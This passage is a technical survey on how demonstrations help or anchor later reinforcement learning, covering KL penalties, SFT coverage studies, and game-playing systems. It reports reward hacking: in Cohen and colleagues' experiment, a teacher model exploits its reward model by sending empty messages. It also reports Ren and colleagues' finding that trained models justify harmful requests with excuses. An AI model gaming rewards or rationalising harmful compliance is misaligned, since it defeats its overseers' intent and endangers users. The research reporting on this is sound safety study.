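Both remedies depend on a reward. Without one, SPReD has no values to compare, and Data-Guided Noise cannot move the centre of its bell curve, so it would only scatter actions around an untrained policy.

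### When the penalty does not hold

Sometimes a designer wants to keep the learner close to its demonstrations because the reward leaves out something important. People may avoid the right side of the table because a child sleeps there, while the robot's reward counts only speed. A penalty for departing from the people's true policy would keep the robot on the left, however weak the penalty, because they never go right. But the robot has only an estimate of that policy, and a careful estimate does not rule out going right.

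Wagenmaker and colleagues use a posterior policy to preserve action coverage. After 300 recordings of "left", this policy gives "right" a probability of 1 in 302. If the reward for going right is 1 point higher and β is 0.1, the robot goes right 98.7% of the time under the penalty formula. Giving undemonstrated actions a small probability allows a learner to discover shortcuts, but also to do things the demonstrator would never have done.

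Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that this weakness persists in unfamiliar situations however much data the imitator has. Their theorem uses an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that might predict the demonstrator. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. The argument has four steps:

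1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator well.
2. Add an instruction that if a certain event ever happens, the program will from then on predict actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. If that event has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions so far, and no demonstration can have favoured one over the other.
4. The longer program therefore keeps a share of about 2^(−Δ) relative to the original, where Δ is the number of bits added.

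If the addition took 20 bits, its share would be about one in a million. A learner could then adopt the reward-maximising behaviour with a total penalty of about 14 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Most of the penalty would come at the start, because once the learner has acted in the new way for a while, the imitator assigns a higher probability to that behaviour, and continuing it adds little.

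The added length depends on how simply a program can describe the reward, the event and the target level of reward, and not directly on the number of demonstrations. More data only means that the simplest event that has not yet occurred is more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly. They compare this to driverless cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

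No computer can run the idealised imitator, so the experiments used a language model, Mixtral, to imitate human conversation. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, also played by Mixtral, and another model rewarded the teacher for how positive the student's replies sounded. The learner could depart from the imitator by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the reward model scored each one as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Conversations had a fixed length, so empty messages left room for more replies, and the teacher also dropped blank lines to fit in more. It spent most of its budget on the first few empty messages. With 10 nats, it managed to send empty messages only part of the time.

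Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the untrained Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. Lengthening the conversation without changing the total budget did not make the 10-nat teacher's silences less common, and it made the 20-nat teacher's silences more common. A low average penalty per word is therefore poor evidence that a model is still behaving like its demonstrators.

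A budget of 10 nats allows a learner to always do something that the imitator does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think, but did not measure, that real teachers respond with repeated silence even less often, which would put the learner further from people than from the imitator. The experiment also did not involve an unprecedented event, and its reward was easy to exploit. It supports the part of the theory in which a learner switches to a simple behaviour with little divergence from the imitator, but it does not test whether near-maximal reward generally comes from simple policies.

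One proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives "left" 70% and "right" 30%, and another gives them 90% and 10%, the imitator chooses "left" 70% of the time and "right" 10% of the time. It asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

If the set contains the true demonstrator, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Limiting the learner's distance from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as applying the same limit to its distance from the demonstrator. Under such a limit, the learner will never go right if the demonstrator never would.

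People must remain available to answer the learner's requests. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have a finite total, so requests become rare but may never stop. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the total would be finite, but the learner would still ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 steps. In an extreme case, the plausible models could disagree so much that every action gets a probability of zero, and the learner could only ask.

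Nobody has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator, so it remains untested. Several trained networks could serve as the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks may miss the same possibility. Even a perfect version, which would keep the robot away from the sleeping child, would limit what the robot can achieve by ruling out harmless shortcuts that the demonstrator would never have taken.

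## Language models: when example answers help or harm later learning

Developers usually teach a language model to reason in two stages. The first is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is behaviour cloning with worked answers as the demonstrations. The model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the question and the answer so far. The worked answers often come from a stronger language model, whose answers include a long *chain of thought* in which it tries ideas, checks them and sometimes starts again. In the second stage, RL fine-tuning, the model being trained writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable.

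In the second stage, the model explores only by sampling answers from its current policy. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of 16 is right, it scores about 3.9 and each wrong one scores about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that is right 1% of the time gets at least one right answer in about 15% of its groups. If it is right 0.01% of the time, that share falls to 0.16%.

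The first stage therefore strongly influences what the model can find in the second. DeepSeek skipped the first stage when training its R1-Zero model, so worked answers are not always necessary. Researchers disagree about when they help.

### Good answers have to be within reach

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs of exploration: how many answers the model has to write, and how many of them someone has to grade. Both can depend on the coverage coefficient

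C = max π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where the maximum runs over all questions x and answers y. Here π_ref is the starting model and π\* is the best policy under a penalty for departing from it. C is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any answer.

Suppose the starting model gives the only right answer to a question once in a million attempts. If a right answer earns 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.05, the best policy under the penalty formula gives that answer 99.8% of the time, so C is about a million. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that has to sample its answers must draw at least on the order of C of them, however it uses the rewards.

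Grading can take much less work. Suppose a list of d numbers, called features, describes each answer, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. An earlier algorithm, XPO, then has to grade only on the order of d²/ε² answers to come within ε of the best policy, even when coverage is poor. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 answers, ignoring constants. However, nobody knows whether XPO's updates can run in a reasonable time. Simpler training methods grade whatever the current policy writes, so poor coverage also increases the number of answers they must grade.

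### Why a better imitator can be a worse starting point

SFT minimises prediction loss, but *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the model with the lowest loss can be a poor choice for the second stage. Suppose 99% of the worked answers use a common method and 1% use a rare one, and only the rare method works on harder problems. The table compares two models. Divergence is the part of the loss that a perfect copy would avoid.

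| | Common method | Rare method | Divergence from the examples | Average attempts to see the rare method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 99% | 1% | 0 | 100 |
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0.071 | 10 |
| Model B | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.036 | 10,000 |

Model B has the lower loss but takes a thousand times as long as model A to produce the rare method. The loss is an average, and the rare method contributes only 1% of it.

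Chen and colleagues therefore look at the worst cases instead of the average. Their *coverage profile* is the share of example answers that the model makes at least N times too improbable:

Cov_N = P[π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N],

where π is the source of the examples and π̂ is the trained model. At N = 50 the profile is zero for model A and 1% for model B.

They prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for *Best-of-N*, in which the model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. For GRPO, they write only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. In a graph-reasoning experiment, divergence fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than divergence did.

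The paper's main result is more encouraging. Ordinary next-token prediction tends to improve coverage faster than it improves the loss, and the coverage guarantee does not weaken as answers get longer. The total divergence, however, can grow in proportion to their length. For example, if 100 recordings all miss an answer that occurs 1% of the time, a model that copies the recorded frequencies has infinite divergence but leaves only 1% of answers uncovered.

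The 1% of example answers that the model fails to cover may still include all the good ones, as in the three-button example, where the demonstrator rarely pressed the button that earned a reward. Chen and colleagues assume that the examples include good answers reasonably often. If 10% of the example answers are correct and the model fails to cover 1% of all example answers, it may miss up to a tenth of the correct ones.

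### Raising and lowering the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed coverage directly, using a film quotation about a box of chocolates as the target. To raise its probability, they used SFT on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples contained the quotation. To lower it, they trained the model to predict the quotation as badly as possible. They then fine-tuned the models with RL, rewarding only the exact words. The table shows how often, in percent, each model produced the quotation before and after RL.

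| Model | Probability lowered | Unmodified | Probability raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 42.8 → 100 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 → 0 | 3.5 → 99.9 | 28.8 → 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 10.0 | 14.0 → 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 8.0 → 92.5 |

The starting probability mattered more than model size. Unmodified Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples and never learned it. Clay and colleagues describe unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as failing entirely, but its rate rose from 0.5% to 10%, so it may have needed more training.

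The result changed with a more informative reward, which rose as the output came closer to the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B then reached nearly 50%. Clay and colleagues next used a competition problem that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation describes two lines, which contain 51 and 67 such pairs and share one, so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a reward for the final answer alone, and 92.2% after training with partial credit. Some of its solutions differed from the worked solution the researchers had used to raise the probability in other models.

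The researchers conclude that RL fine-tuning can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. But the partial credit came from another model that looked for five steps in the solution to this one problem, so the reward supplied much of the information that a demonstration would have contained. After the researchers suppressed the correct answer, the model learned to earn more partial credit but never produced that answer.

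### When a higher score leads to a worse result

Development teams often choose the model with the best test score after SFT for RL fine-tuning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used no penalty for departing from the SFT model during RL, so the examples could have a lasting effect only through RL's starting point.

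In one comparison on a mathematics test, Llama3-8B models trained once on more varied examples scored about 5% lower after SFT than models trained repeatedly on fewer examples, but about 6% higher after RL fine-tuning. Across one set of Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Training Qwen3-4B repeatedly on the same examples raised its score after SFT well above the untrained model's, but lowered its score after RL.

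Short examples had a similar effect. They resembled what the models already wrote, so the models learned from them quickly, but the final results were worse than with examples of varied length. Some repetition helped, however. With the same amount of SFT, two passes over half the examples usually gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL fine-tuning.

The average score can hide the variety that RL fine-tuning needs. Suppose a test has two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, and another solves each 40% of the time. The first model has the higher average, 50% to 40%, but the second model is almost certain to solve both problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. The share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts is called *Pass@k*.

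Kang and colleagues found that Pass@64 predicted the final ranking of models better than the average score did. They measured this with rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings are identical. When they varied the amount and repetition of training, using Pass@64 instead of the average score raised the correlation with the final ranking from 0.75 to 0.95 for Llama and from 0.78 to 0.92 for Mistral, a 12-billion-parameter model. When they varied the choice of examples, it raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.94 for Llama and from 0.70 to 0.98 for Mistral. Each figure comes from only 10 to 17 trained models.

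### What students copy from a teacher

Correct examples can also teach bad habits. Kang and colleagues cite *SFT or RL?* (2025), a study of models that work with both images and text, for the view that SFT generalises poorly and that RL without SFT does better. The study describes the problem of pseudo-reasoning, in which a student imitates the form of a teacher's reasoning without reasoning its way to the answer.

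Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, ran a controlled test of teaching style. They had two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, solve about 500,000 mathematics problems. They kept only correct solutions, covering the same problems for both teachers, and trained four student models on each teacher's answers. The table gives the students' average percentage scores on five mathematics tests.

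| Student | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 | Taught by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had lower training loss, about 0.2 to 0.3 compared with 0.6, but performed worse. Neither longer training nor allowing longer answers closed the performance gap. Much of the difference in loss came from routine text, such as simple arithmetic, which was easy to predict and made up more of DeepSeek-R1's answers.

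Another model then sorted the steps of each solution by type. In DeepSeek-R1's answers, 33.3% of steps proposed a new approach and 62.0% developed the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal immediately with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b. If each step depends only on the one before, at least three more proposals would directly follow the first about 15% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 4% for gpt-oss-120b. The students inherited this difference, and some of DeepSeek-R1's students kept returning to ideas that had already failed.

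To test whether the branching caused the harm, Li and colleagues removed examples in which many steps contained words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4% to 59.6% when it trained only on the half with the least branching, and fell to 56.2% with the half with the most. Removing the longest fifth of the answers lowered the average to 54.5%, so length was not the problem. Filtering out branching closed less than half of the gap between the two teachers, so branching probably explains only part of it.

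This experiment had no RL stage, so it does not show whether the less scattered students would have stayed ahead after RL fine-tuning. Branching that wastes effort in a student's final answers might still give RL more approaches to select from, and the reward could then discourage the useless ones.

A teacher's style might also hurt a student in a simpler way, by replacing a practised way of reasoning with an unpractised one. If so, the student would do worse even with a stronger teacher, mainly on problems that need many steps. But it would still have its old ability, and a little training on its own earlier answers should recover most of the lost performance. This harm would therefore be easier to reverse than the loss of a method that the student no longer tries.

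### Evidence that large sets of examples help

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable view of SFT in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained two models on up to 889,000 of DeepSeek-R1's answers and compared this with RL alone and with LUFFY, which mixes expert answers into RL fine-tuning. The table shows average scores on a set of mathematics tests.

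| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | about 71.5 | 3.0 |
| LUFFY | about 71.5 | 8.5 |
| SFT alone | 76.9 | 67.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 78.1 | 68.7 |

Llama3.2-3B scored only 2.1 before training. It rarely produced a right answer, so RL alone had almost none to reinforce, as the theory of coverage predicts. SFT accounts for nearly all of its improvement.

To find the best time to switch to RL, Ding and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each run and estimated the score it would approach with unlimited RL fine-tuning. They call this score the *ceiling*, and the gap between it and the SFT score the model's *plasticity*. With the full set of examples, switching early gave a ceiling of 80.7, while waiting until the loss on held-out examples levelled off gave 84.0. But when they kept training on 102,000 easy examples until the held-out loss had risen by more than 10%,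 plasticity dropped sharply and the ceiling fell. These ceilings are extrapolations, and no model reached them.

Training on 1,000 carefully chosen answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 74.1 with about a seventy-fifth of the computation that the full set needed to reach the same score. The score then stopped rising, while training on the full set raised it to 77.3 and left more room for improvement through RL. Average plasticity was 7.3 points with the full set and 4.9 with the 1,000 answers. Harder examples also helped when the number of examples was the same.

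The comparison with LUFFY is uneven because LUFFY used only a small part of the full set, a mixture of about 37,000 questions with expert answers. Ding and colleagues report that methods of this kind converged less well on the full set. DeepSeek-R1 was also much stronger than either student. The results show that copying a far better demonstrator is valuable, but they provide little evidence about copying one that the learner should overtake.

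Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, looked at how many different solutions a model can produce. They drew 256 answers to each problem from each model and grouped answers with similar wording. The table shows the average number of groups per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Model | Distinct correct solutions | Distinct incorrect solutions |
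|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| After RL | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| After SFT | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| After SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 |

SFT added correct solutions. RL mainly removed incorrect ones, but it usually removed some correct ones too. On the 2025 competition, the number of distinct correct solutions was 14.4 after SFT and 7.0 after both stages. RL makes a typical answer better but reduces variety, which would explain why a starting model sometimes overtakes its RL-trained version when both have many attempts.

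Matsutani and colleagues compared models that different organisations had already released, so the models differ in data and amount of training as well as method. The count also favours accurate models, because a model with only ten correct answers out of 256 cannot have more than ten groups, however varied its thinking is. Even so, the large increase after SFT does not fit the idea that imitation always narrows what a learner tries. Examples can widen the search when the demonstrator knows methods that the learner lacks.

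### Why the studies disagree

Training length explains some of the disagreement. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked answers. After one pass, the model was better at mathematics, but it had gained little in other kinds of reasoning and followed instructions less well. Earlier studies had stopped at about this point and concluded that SFT does not generalise. After eight passes, the model was better than before training in all of these areas, including programming, where its score rose from 37.5% to 55.1%.

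The model's answers became very long early in training, when it performed worst, and then shortened as it recovered. It seems to have learned to imitate the style of careful reasoning before it could reason that way effectively. This may also explain why switching to RL too early worked poorly in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

Two studies found that repeating examples raised scores straight after SFT. Ren and colleagues found that, for the same number of training steps, eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on the 2024 competition, compared with 48.0% for one pass over all 20,480. Kang and colleagues also found that heavy repetition was harmful, but only after RL fine-tuning, which Ren and colleagues did not apply to their SFT models. The best SFT schedule for a model that will receive no further training may therefore be too long for one that will.

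The content of the examples also matters. When Ren and colleagues replaced the long answers with short human-written solutions of uneven quality to the same problems, Qwen3-14B's programming score fell to 20.4%, far below its starting score. But when they trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a simple game of combining numbers to reach a target, its score on the 2024 competition rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. The game teaches hardly any mathematics, so the model probably learned a procedure of trying, checking and going back. So copying a teacher's search helped here, although it had harmed DeepSeek-R1's students in the comparison of two teachers, where the search moved to a new idea before working out the last one.

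How much a student model gains from examples depends on what it can already do. On the same examples, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while one with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, and its answers stayed long. A larger model is not always more able, and the Countdown examples helped Qwen3-14B more than they helped a weaker 20-billion-parameter model. A stronger student also does not always need more examples. Llama3.2-3B could hardly begin RL without them, whereas Qwen3-4B could already find right answers, and most of the example sets that Kang and colleagues tried made its final result worse. A mixture of very long and very short examples improved it.

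Prediction loss on held-out examples can be a useful guide when comparing models on the same kind of answers. In such comparisons, Ding and colleagues found that lower loss went with a higher ceiling, with a correlation of −0.92, and Kang and colleagues also found the loss useful. Between two teachers, however, lower loss went with the worse one, because its text was easier to predict. Kang and colleagues advise against using loss to compare different sets of examples, and use Pass@64 instead.

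Ren and colleagues found that training on the long mathematics answers made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though none of the demonstrations showed a harmful answer. One trained model's reasoning included an excuse for answering, such as an educational purpose, in 67.3% of responses, compared with 6.3% before training. The figure was 31.0% when they trained on the same problems and final answers without the long reasoning. They suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own reluctance as one.

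Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and from models with at most 32 billion parameters. It suggests that examples anchor a language model, holding back its later learning, when they make useful alternatives rare. This happens most easily when the examples are few, similar, or repeated for too long. Examples extend later learning when they add methods that the model could not have found itself.

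### Showing the expert's answer only when it is needed

A designer can let the model query the expert during RL, instead of finishing imitation before RL begins. This selective guidance is meant to supply correct answers only where the model can't produce them itself.

LUFFY adds expert answers to the groups of answers that the model learns from. If all 16 of the model's own answers are wrong, a correct expert answer gives the model a better answer to learn from. For each question, UPT trains on the expert's answer if the model's own rewards are below a threshold, and otherwise uses ordinary RL. Prefix-RFT shows the model the beginning of an expert answer and lets it write the rest.

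Starting partway through an expert's answer can greatly shorten the search, as it did in the maze with filmed forks. Restarts are easy here because restoring the state only means copying some text. The model may also find a better ending than the expert's, but it can't improve the part it was given.

These methods' results depend heavily on the starting model. In Ding and colleagues' tests, LUFFY and UPT learned quickly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already specialised in mathematics. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, UPT did worse than GRPO, which used no expert answers. Another method, SRFT, which adjusts the weight on imitation according to how uncertain the model is, had scores that varied 2.6 times as much as those of a stable RL method. On Llama3.2-3B, UPT reached 12.2, ahead of both LUFFY and RL alone, so expert answers helped a model that could rarely succeed by itself. But UPT was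 far behind SFT, which used many more examples.

A reward threshold also gives UPT no basis for showing the model an expert's better method once the model can solve a question in some way. If the expert's method is worse than the model's, nothing in UPT prompts the model to look for a third method.

### Looking for a different kind of answer

An exploration bonus can encourage variety without relying on an expert. Counting exact answers would not work, since a language model can reword the same solution endlessly. But the model's internal layers turn each answer into a list of numbers, and solutions that use the same method may have similar lists. A *representation-based* bonus rewards answers whose lists differ from those seen so far. One standard form is

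bonus = φᵀ(Λ + λI)⁻¹φ,

where φ is the list for the new answer and Λ is built from earlier answers in the same way as in behavioural exploration. Suppose that nine earlier answers factored an equation and one tried every value, and that each method has its own direction in the list. With λ = 1, another answer by factoring earns 1/10, another by trying values earns 1/2, and a method that nobody has tried earns 1.

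Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses features like these to choose which answers to grade. It draws many answers from the starting model and uses them to steer towards informative ones. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of answers to grade depends on the number of features and the required accuracy, but not on coverage. The number of answers to draw grows with C, and their lower bound shows that this is unavoidable.

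They also prove a limit on methods that only add an exploration bonus to the training objective and then sample normally from the trained policy. In the worst case, no such method can use both few grades and little computing time, even when coverage is good. To keep both low, a method has to put extra effort into choosing among answers as the model writes them. Under further assumptions about the features, exploring one step at a time can replace the need for coverage of whole answers with a need for coverage of single steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, this reduces the coverage ratio from about a million to 2.

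These proofs apply to a simplified model, roughly a network in which only the last layer changes, and they assume its features are useful. If the internal layers represent two methods in the same way, the bonus does not distinguish them. If they represent a change of tone as a large difference, the model can earn the bonus just by changing its tone, much as a curious agent earns one by watching static.

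### What checkable answers leave untested

In nearly all these experiments, a program could check the final answer, so they test anchoring more directly than reward-free exploration.

Clay and colleagues came closest to removing the reward by replacing it with random numbers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on 100 mathematics questions, its mathematics scores rose. With a broad set of 10,000 prompts, the scores improved very little on one test and fell on another. OLMo 3, which has a weaker background in mathematics, dropped from 86% to about 32% on a school arithmetic test after training on 100 questions, while its general knowledge hardly changed.

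They attribute the difference to how often each answer appears. On a narrow set of questions, a model's usual answers receive the most random rewards because they appear most often, and so they become even more common. This helps the model if those answers are right and harms it if they are wrong.

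## What the records of large systems show

Published accounts of the largest systems are like case reports in medicine, because developers usually train each system only once and often change several things at once. Four of these accounts are useful here because the developers tried to do without human examples and reported the results.

### Go: stronger without human games

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its developers had first trained it to predict strong players' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program trained without human games. It was given the rules and began by playing at random.

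AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search uses these outputs to examine possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would. The network then learns to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. This resembles behaviour cloning, except that the demonstrator is the program's own search, which gets stronger as the network improves.

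The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Self-play can therefore outperform imitation, but this comparison does not show whether starting with imitation harms later self-play, because the human-trained network had no self-play training.

A comparison with AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89 games to 11. The human games may have held Master back, but so may its hand-designed descriptions of the board. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that had beaten Lee is weaker evidence, because that version had an older design.

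### StarCraft and Minecraft: lost without human data

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and direct them in real time. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. After reinforcement learning against a league of other agents, it was better than 99.8%.

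AlphaStar's developers kept using human data during reinforcement learning. They penalized the agent for departing from the cloned policy and often gave it a bonus for building things in the same order as a player in a recorded game. In an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes, an agent trained without any human data was far weaker.

Vinyals and colleagues explain why exploration fails. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will lose more often at first because it does not know how to use them. Building aircraft and fighting well with them takes thousands of correct steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce, so the agent goes back to ground units. In this case, the agent's habits keep it from exploring, and the demonstrations show it an alternative.

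Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) had a similar result in *Video PreTraining* (VPT) with Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making tools. They recorded about 2,000 hours of play along with the players' key presses and mouse movements. They trained a network on these recordings to infer a player's actions from video, and used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained a policy to imitate the labelled videos.

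In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the agent had ten minutes per episode to work towards a diamond pickaxe and received a reward for obtaining each item needed along the way.

| Starting point | What reinforcement learning achieved |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward, and never collected logs reliably |
| Cloned from the online videos | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but did not smelt iron |
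| Cloned, then trained further on videos of early play | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| The same, without a penalty for departing from the clone | Made only the first few items, up to a crafting table |

The third agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, compared with 57% for people given the same goal and time. However, people made a diamond pickaxe more often, in 12% of episodes.

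The agent with random weights failed because breaking a log by hand takes three seconds, which is 60 consecutive actions with the attack button held down. An agent with a 50% chance of pressing the button at each action would do this about once in 10¹⁸ tries, even if it were already facing a tree.

The second agent seems to have had a problem with action coverage. Baker and colleagues suggest that its cloned policy smelted iron too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour. They attribute the fourth agent's failure to forgetting the later skills it had copied. It lost them while practising the first items, before it had earned any reward for them. Anchoring helped here by preserving those skills until they became useful.

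### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: examples added back

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, write that they trained R1-Zero without worked answers because human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored. They based the reward on simple rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

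But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek went back to the starting model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning. Some of these were R1-Zero answers that people had edited. The table gives percentage scores at each stage.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
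| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| R1 after a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| After about 800,000 more examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| After a final round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

After its first round of reinforcement learning, R1 was still slightly worse than R1-Zero at mathematics, but much better at programming and following instructions. The examples R1 was first trained on may have reduced its mathematical ability. But DeepSeek had also added a reward for keeping to one language, which it says slightly lowered performance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples.

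DeepSeek also tested a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, which reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% when trained on R1's answers instead. Copying the teacher worked better when a much stronger one already existed, as in the SFT-then-RL experiments with small models. But R1's own training had relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

### What separates the cases

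All four systems received a reward, so the presence of a reward does not explain why only some needed demonstrations. The systems differ in how often an untrained learner succeeds, whether the task becomes harder as the learner improves, and how many resources each attempt takes.

| Task | Success at the start | Source of gradually harder tasks | Attempts | Result without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
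| Go | One side wins every game | An equally strong opponent | Fast simulation, about 19 games a second | Beat the version that started from human games |
| StarCraft II | Useful strategies very rare | Other agents in the league | Thousands of steps per game | Far weaker |
| Minecraft | Almost none | Rewards for successive items | 12,000 actions per episode | Almost no progress |
| Mathematics (R1-Zero) | 15.6% on the competition test | Questions of varied difficulty | Text that a program can check | Strong, but hard to read |

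Early success seems to matter most. Self-play alone was not enough in StarCraft, but R1-Zero did well without worked answers. If every question had a 15.6% chance of a right answer, a group of 16 answers would contain at least one about 93% of the time, so reinforcement learning would have correct answers to reinforce from the start. R1-Zero owed that early success to pretraining on large amounts of text, which is itself a form of imitation. It therefore shows only that a learner can do without worked answers after pretraining, not without human examples altogether.

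Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and a fifth complicates any pattern they suggest. OpenAI Five (2019) beat the world champions at Dota 2, a complex team game, after learning through self-play without human recordings. Its designers gave it frequent rewards for intermediate achievements and scripted some of its decisions. This suggests that detailed rewards can provide some of the guidance that demonstrations provided in StarCraft.

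### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games that tests whether an agent can work out what success means. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched it in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do, or how to win. The agent learns from the prompt only that this is a game and that the goal is to win.

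The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. Players can rely on basic ideas, such as objects persisting and colliding. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has already learned. The designers also tested the games with random play, and later levels had to remain unsolved after a million random steps. A random player could sometimes complete a first level, with a 1 in 355 chance in one game.

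The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people playing for the first time. If a typical person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more, so in a six-level game the first level contributes 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. The total for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so excelling on early levels cannot make up for missing later ones.

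Thinking doesn't count against an agent's score under these rules, but every experiment in the game does, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting a level also counts as an action. The benchmark therefore rewards choosing informative actions, and an agent that tries everything scores badly even if it wins.

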